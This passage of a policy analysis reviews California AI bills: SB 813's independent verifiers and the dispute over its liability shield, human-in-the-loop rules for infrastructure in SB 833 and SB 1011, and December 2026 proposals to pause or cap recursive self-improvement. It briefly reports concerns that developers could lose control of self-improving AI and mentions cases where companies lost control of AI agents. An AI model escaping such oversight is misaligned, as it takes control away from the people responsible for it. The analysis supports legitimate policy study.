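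The liability shield was the most disputed part of the bill. According to the bill's findings, less risk of litigation would encourage investment and promote "heightened care". The committee's staff argued that the threat of paying damages is what makes companies careful, and that a certified developer would have little reason to do more than the certificate required. They gave the example of a company that noticed serious faults in certified self-driving software but put the cars on the road anyway. If one of the cars killed a pedestrian, they argued, the family could sue neither the company nor the developer. A court might have found the company's conduct to be intentional misconduct, which the defense did not cover, but the bill clearly protected companies that were merely negligent. The staff added that companies would have a reason not to look for dangers, because knowing about one could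 make their conduct seem intentional.

The Consumer Attorneys of California, which represents plaintiffs' lawyers, argued that the shield was unnecessary because courts could already consider whether a company had followed good industry standards. It also argued that victims should not lose their rights because an MRO's standards were poor. McNerney did not really win this argument and conceded twice, first by accepting the presumption and then by deleting it.

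The offer of protection also failed to win over the industry's main lobbyists. The Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, TechNet and Chamber of Progress, opposed the bill while it still contained the affirmative defense. Individual developers might have wanted the protection more than their trade groups did, but the groups' opposition gives little reason to think it would have persuaded developers to take part.

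Fathom and McNerney expected a "race to the top", in which companies would compete to earn respected certificates. The committee's staff predicted the reverse, because MROs competing for clients would be tempted to lower their standards. The staff's argument was more convincing for the March 2025 version. Any valid certificate would have given the same defense in court, so a developer that mainly wanted protection could have chosen the most lenient MRO. Under the enacted law, a jury can ask how rigorous an audit was, which makes a lenient one less valuable.

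### What the enacted law requires

The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives GovOps until 1 January 2028 to set up the system. By then the agency must publish what applicants have to submit, the criteria for designating an IVO, and the procedures for suspending or removing one. Grounds for removal include conflicts of interest, false statements in an application and lapses in cybersecurity. The chaptered text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires applicants to disclose the benchmarks and methods they plan to use. GovOps must consider whether applicants can assess an AI system's risks, have enough technical staff and are independent of the companies they assess.

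An IVO may charge the developer it assesses a reasonable market rate, but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the result. This rules out a bonus for a favorable report, but a developer that gets an unfavorable one can still hire a different IVO next time. The bill's 24 August version also barred IVOs from depending financially on the companies they assessed. Amendments two days later removed the word "financial" from that rule, though GovOps must still consider whether an IVO keeps financial relationships from affecting its judgment. An IVO that earned most of its income from one large developer might therefore qualify. Anthropic, which supported SB 813, had suggested a stronger safeguard in its policy framework, public or pooled funding for evaluators.

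GovOps must also convene working groups to help identify standards and shape the criteria. The groups must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, and GovOps must report their findings to the legislature. Each IVO must report annually to GovOps and the legislature on its standards, its methods, and any relevant changes in its governance or funding. It may redact trade secrets and security information if it explains what kind of material it removed and why.

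These reports do not have to include the IVO's findings. The March 2025 version would have required yearly reports on the capabilities and risks of AI models and on the overall results of certification. That information would have been useful to legislators whether or not the bill had a liability shield.

### The companion bill, AB 1405

SB 813's companion bill is AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. In 2025, AB 1405 proposed that AI auditors enroll with GovOps and meet minimum standards when they carried out audits under state law, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). MLex's *California lawmakers proposing third-party assessments of AI systems* (2026) reported that McNerney and Bauer-Kahan announced on 17 June 2026 that they would combine their efforts. SB 813 would supply standards and AB 1405 a register of auditors, and neither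 bill would take effect without the other, according to McNerney's office in *Sen. McNerney and Asm. Bauer-Kahan Partner on AI Safety Standards and Verification*.

The Senate Appropriations Committee approved AB 1405 by 5 votes to 2 on 13 August (California Senate Appropriations Committee, *Senate Appropriations Hearing Results*, 2026). AB 1405 and SB 813 became law on the same day, as chapters 178 and 179 respectively (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). By then McNerney had removed the clause that made SB 813 depend on AB 1405.

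### What draws developers in without the shield

TechNet raised this problem in January 2026, writing that the version without the shield "lacks clear incentives". Fathom answered that companies verified by an IVO would have an advantage over their competitors. This is plausible for a company that sells AI to hospitals or banks, which may want proof of safety before they buy, but less so for a consumer chatbot, whose users are unlikely to check who assessed it. The Judiciary Committee's staff had suggested in 2025 that the trust of customers and government buyers might be enough of an incentive, but the enacted law does not require state agencies to prefer assessed systems.

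Section 8898.4 gives developers a modest incentive to get audited, because they can show a good audit to a jury. The Business Software Alliance feared that this would make voluntary audits "a de facto expectation" and make a company without one look careless. The law does not forbid a plaintiff's lawyer from arguing that such a company was careless.

The strongest incentive would be a separate law requiring assessments. Anthropic called SB 813 a "simple but important step" and said more was needed to ensure that outside experts evaluate developers' safeguards. In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory third-party testing of the most powerful models. A federal discussion draft published that month would have required large frontier developers to retain federally licensed IVOs, and a December 2026 proposal in California would give IVOs a compulsory role. Until such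 a law passes, SB 813 will increase the supply of qualified assessors more than demand for them.

### Is it the first such law?

In *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, McNerney's office called SB 813 a "first-in-the-nation framework" for third-party assessments of AI's safety risks. Illinois had already gone further in one respect with SB 315, which became law earlier in 2026 and requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor checks the developer's compliance with the law and has a right to see all the material it reasonably needs. The developer must publish a summary of the findings, and state officials can obtain the full report.

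California's law gives assessors no such right of access, and developers don't have to let them in. But it is broader in that it covers all kinds of AI systems. It also has the state vet assessors, while Illinois leaves auditors to follow generally accepted standards and best practices. McNerney's claim is reasonable if it means the first state system for designating expert assessors, but not if it means the first state law on independent checks of AI safety. Even the narrower claim depends on whether a Connecticut pilot program counts, which TechNet described to legislators as a similar framework.

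## Human control of infrastructure and self-improving AI

McNerney has also tried to keep people in charge of the AI that helps run essential services. SB 833 (2025) covered state agencies and SB 1011 (2026) covered electricity and gas utilities, but both died in the legislature. On 7 December 2026, the first day of the new session, he introduced a package that would temporarily halt work on AI that improves itself.

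### SB 833 and the human in the loop

The earliest version of SB 833 declared an intent to prohibit AI from making or carrying out any plan on critical infrastructure, according to the digests in CalMatters' *SB 833*. McNerney then replaced the proposed ban with a "human in the loop" requirement, which means a system must wait for a person's approval before it acts.

The bill defined critical infrastructure to include dams, energy, health care, financial services and farming, among many other sectors. But it imposed duties only on "operators", and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 833* (2025) shows that these were state agencies that run, oversee or control access to such infrastructure. Caltrans, the state transportation department, would probably have had to follow the rules for the AI it has tested on traffic signals, but a private power company would not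 have been covered.

Under the July 2025 text, each agency that used AI or an automated decision system (ADS) in this way had to put at least one trained employee in charge of overseeing it. That employee had to make sure a person watched the system in real time and approved every plan or action before the system carried it out. If the employee found that waiting for approval was "substantially disruptive", the agency could let the system act and review its actions periodically instead. The employee also had to assess the system's risks every year and send a summary to the state's Department of Technology.

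The committee's staff thought this exception gave agencies the flexibility they needed. Caltrans could fairly say that approving each change to a traffic light would defeat the purpose of the software. But the bill did not define "substantially disruptive", and no one outside the agency had to agree that the exception applied. An understaffed agency could have used it for decisions that could easily wait.

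The Senate passed SB 833 by 37 to 0, and the Assembly privacy committee approved it by 15 to 0 in July 2025. By then McNerney had agreed to remove the bill's system for reporting AI accidents, which was TechNet's main objection. That system would have required private companies as well as agencies to report accidents, within four hours in the most urgent cases. TechNet argued that the reports would contain trade secrets and that the state might not be able to protect them from hackers.

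Cost was probably a large part of why the bill failed. The Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 833* (2025) estimated that the bill could cost state agencies a total of tens of millions of dollars a year. The Office of Emergency Services alone expected to spend $4.6 million in the first year. The committee sent the bill to its suspense file in August 2025 and held it there for good on 13 August 2026.

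It is also unclear how many systems the agencies would have reported. In an earlier state survey of "high-risk" automated decision systems, all 198 agencies that replied said they had none. The survey's definition differed from SB 833's, but the privacy committee's staff found the answer hard to reconcile with the agencies' wide use of AI.

### A fault on a power line

If a branch blows against a power line, an automatic recloser, a kind of switch on the line, detects the fault and cuts the power in a fraction of a second. If the fault is temporary, the recloser turns the power back on. Nobody could read a request for approval in a fraction of a second, and a delay in cutting the power could start a wildfire.

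SB 833 would not have affected a utility's recloser. If a state agency had owned one, the agency could have used the exception for cases where requiring approval would be disruptive, let the recloser work by itself and checked its records later. An earlier draft exempted only existing systems that a pause would destabilize, so a newly installed recloser might have needed a person's approval each time it operated.

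SB 1011 did worse on this test when McNerney introduced it in February 2026. It barred utilities from using a high-risk automated decision system unless a person approved the result, and it classed isolating faults as a high-risk use. It also banned high-risk systems that could act independently. The Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications' *SB 1011* (2026) warned that these rules would cover reclosers and the valves that shut off gas in an earthquake, and might prevent utilities from using them. The bill also required 18 months of testing before use, but it was unclear whether this applied to equipment already in service.

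The California Municipal Utilities Association called the bill "a de-facto ban" on automated decision systems at publicly owned utilities. It pointed out that the bill exempted spam filters but not the tools that utilities use to prevent fires and outages. The association was right about the recloser, because the bill would have disabled that safety device.

That is not a good argument against human approval of slower decisions. SB 1011 also covered software that decides which trees to clear first or updates maps of the network. A person can check a map before a crew relies on it, and the delay does little harm. For a recloser, an engineer could approve the settings in advance and study the logs afterwards. A person would then remain responsible for how the device behaves without having to approve each action.

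### The rewriting and end of SB 1011

McNerney rewrote the bill in April along the lines the energy committee had suggested. The new version left the detailed rules to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates investor-owned utilities and would have had to adopt standards by 1 January 2028. Local public utilities would have needed policies consistent with those standards. The bill now covered "artificial intelligence models", meaning systems that infer from their input how to produce an output. A recloser that follows fixed settings would probably fall outside that definition.

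The April text also set criteria for human review, which SB 947 does not do for firing. It required reviewers to have relevant expertise, enough time and information, and the power to reject the system's output without being penalized. It also barred utilities from setting performance targets that made rejection impractical. The marked-up text in GovBuddy's *SB 1011* (2026) shows that McNerney removed these criteria in May. The amended bill would still have made the commission require human approval for high-risk and safety-sensitive uses and decide how many staff a meaningful review needed.

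The unions that sponsored SB 1011 also wanted to protect jobs. As introduced, it required 180 days' notice of any system that would change workers' duties or staffing, and it barred some layoffs until the utility had tried retraining or redeployment. The May version was weaker but still directed the commission to ensure that AI did not displace employees needed for safe service.

The April rewrite did not satisfy the main opponents. In the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 1011* (2026), the California Chamber of Commerce argued that the new definition still covered decades of standard utility technology. The Southern California Public Power Authority objected that the bill would extend the commission's power to utilities that answer to local elected officials. Other opponents doubted that the commission was equipped to regulate AI. The last objection is the weakest because the commission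 already regulates the safety of the same equipment, though it would have had to hire or train people who understood AI.

SB 1011 passed three Senate committees but never received a floor vote. McNerney moved it to the inactive file on 28 May 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1011* (2026), and it died when the session ended.

### The December 2026 package

Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI to build better AI, with each generation speeding up the next. The worry is that models could improve faster than people can test them, and that their developers could lose control of them. Companies already use AI to help train new models. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who now runs the safety research firm Guidelight AI Standards, argues that this speeds up both the technology and its dangers.

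The San Francisco Focal's *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026) describes two of McNerney's proposals. One would temporarily pause development of recursive self-improvement. The other would require continuous human oversight of AI development by outside evaluators established by an earlier bill, presumably the independent verification organizations (IVOs) of SB 813. The package also calls for safety standards and emergency shutdown plans, according to KTVU's *California senator introduces 'landmark' AI bills* (2026).

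The San Francisco Focal did not give the bills' numbers, the length of the pause, the developers it would cover or the penalty for ignoring it. The last three will largely determine how strict the pause is. A six-month halt at a few companies would be modest compared with an indefinite one for anyone who trains a model.

The evaluator proposal would make compulsory what SB 813 leaves voluntary, but there might not yet be any IVOs to do the work when it takes effect. A bill signed in 2027 would normally take effect on 1 January 2028, which is also the state's deadline for setting up the IVO system.

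A shutdown plan could also mean several things. The proposed federal AI Kill Switch Act is more specific. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to do so, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). A written plan without that ability would be of little use in an emergency. If the AI were running part of a power grid, the plan would also have to specify what would take over.

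### A pause or a speed limit

State senator Josh Becker introduced a rival bill, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, on the same day. Attorney General Rob Bonta and the advocacy groups Encode and the Secure AI Project are sponsoring it. The San Francisco Focal's *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reported that the bill would limit the share of its computing power a company could use for recursive self-improvement. Companies would also have to wait before using a new model internally to train others. The state's Office of Emergency Services would review both limits every three months.

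Becker said the bill would apply to the five labs moving fastest, but did not name them. The labs would publish monthly reports on how much computing power they used for safety and how much for making models more capable, and independent evaluators would check the figures. According to the newspaper's somewhat different account the next day, the emergency office could impose limits only after certain findings about the pace of development. If that is right, the bill would at first mainly require reporting.

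The best argument for McNerney's pause is that nobody knows how fast AI can safely improve itself. If self-improvement could become uncontrollable within weeks, an office that reviews data every three months might act too late. A pause doesn't require officials to guess the right limit. But it needs a condition for ending, or developers could resume the same work with the same risks when it expires. Representative Ro Khanna's planned federal bill includes such a condition and would ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist, according to Stan (2026) in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*.

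Becker's approach would let the state respond to evidence, and the monthly reports would give it information it now lacks. The waiting period could be more effective than the cap. For example, if a lab had to wait three months before using each new model to help train the next, it could complete at most four such steps a year. The cap limits only the share of computing power used for self-improvement, so a lab that doubled its total computing power could double that work without exceeding the cap. The emergency office could lower the cap in response, but it would need staff who could judge what the labs were doing.

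Based on the available details, Becker's bill looks easier to carry out, mainly because it allows for mistakes. A pause would be the better choice if the danger were severe and close.

### What counts as self-improvement

Both bills depend on a definition that will be hard to write. AI already writes most of the code at the leading labs. If an engineer asks a model to fix a bug in the software that trains its successor, the model has helped build better AI. A pause that covered this would stop much of the labs' ordinary work.

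A narrower law could cover only AI that improves itself without human intervention, which is how the San Francisco Focal described the target. Under such a law, a lab could have a model design and run a thousand experiments, ask an employee to approve the best result with a click, and argue that a human had intervened.

A poor definition would do less harm under Becker's cap than under a pause. If a lab wrongly classed some of its work as ordinary engineering, it would report too low a share under the cap, but the evaluators could correct the figure. Under a pause, the same classification would determine whether the work was legal.

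### Moving away and federal law

A strict state law might also lead developers to do the restricted research elsewhere. Bonta said California had a special responsibility to act because so many AI companies are there. Their presence gives the state some leverage, but a company can keep its offices in San Francisco and train models in another state. McNerney could write the pause to cover any developer that does business in California, though courts limit how far a state can control conduct outside its borders. Even this broader version would not bind a foreign lab that stayed out of the state.

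Some people in the industry want a slower pace, but not necessarily one set by a single state. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, signed a July 2026 statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, it asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development. The signatories requested the means to slow down without agreeing to stop.

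Federal law could override both California bills. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that his administration considered too burdensome, Gizmodo reported. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute by itself, but Congress can override one, and the administration can ask a court to strike one down.

If Congress passed a ban like Khanna's and left state laws alone, McNerney's pause could probably stand, because a company that stopped the research would comply with both laws. If Congress instead allowed the research under federal conditions and barred states from adding their own, federal law would override both the pause and Becker's cap. Bonta said he was "not holding my breath" for Congress to pass legislation like Becker's.

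### McNerney's changing view of the danger

In 2022 McNerney dismissed the idea of AI taking over the world. His first infrastructure bill, SB 833, was about keeping control of specific systems. When the Senate passed it in June 2025, his office's *Senate Approves McNerney's Bill to Ensure Human Oversight of AI* quoted him on "putting a human in the loop". In a statement to the Assembly privacy committee that July, he said AI "must remain a tool controlled by humans, not the other way around".

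In early 2026, McNerney was still talking mostly about malfunctions. In support of SB 1011, he warned that AI can "hallucinate", or make things up, and could cause equipment failures and blackouts. He also said it could make the grid more efficient and speed up the response to wildfires. *California lawmaker is trying again on AI in infrastructure* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026) quoted him saying that AI should support human decisions rather than replace them.

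McNerney's language was much stronger by 9 September 2026, when Newsom signed SB 813. In the statement from his office, he said people had learned "just this week" that the most powerful AI systems, working with AI agents, "pose real threats to humanity". He did not say what the new evidence was. The Manteca Bulletin's *McNerney speaking at United Nations on AI safety risks* then announced that he would address world leaders and AI experts in New York on 24 September. The announcement does not confirm that he gave the talk.

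At an Assembly hearing on 27 October, other legislators questioned AI executives about cases where companies had lost control of AI agents. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote SB 813's companion bill, promised a "comprehensive" package of bills for the new session, according to Leathley (2026), in *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*.

The legislature is unlikely to finish work on the December bills before late summer 2027 and could take until 2028. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so McNerney will have to persuade his successor, whom Californians elected in November 2026.
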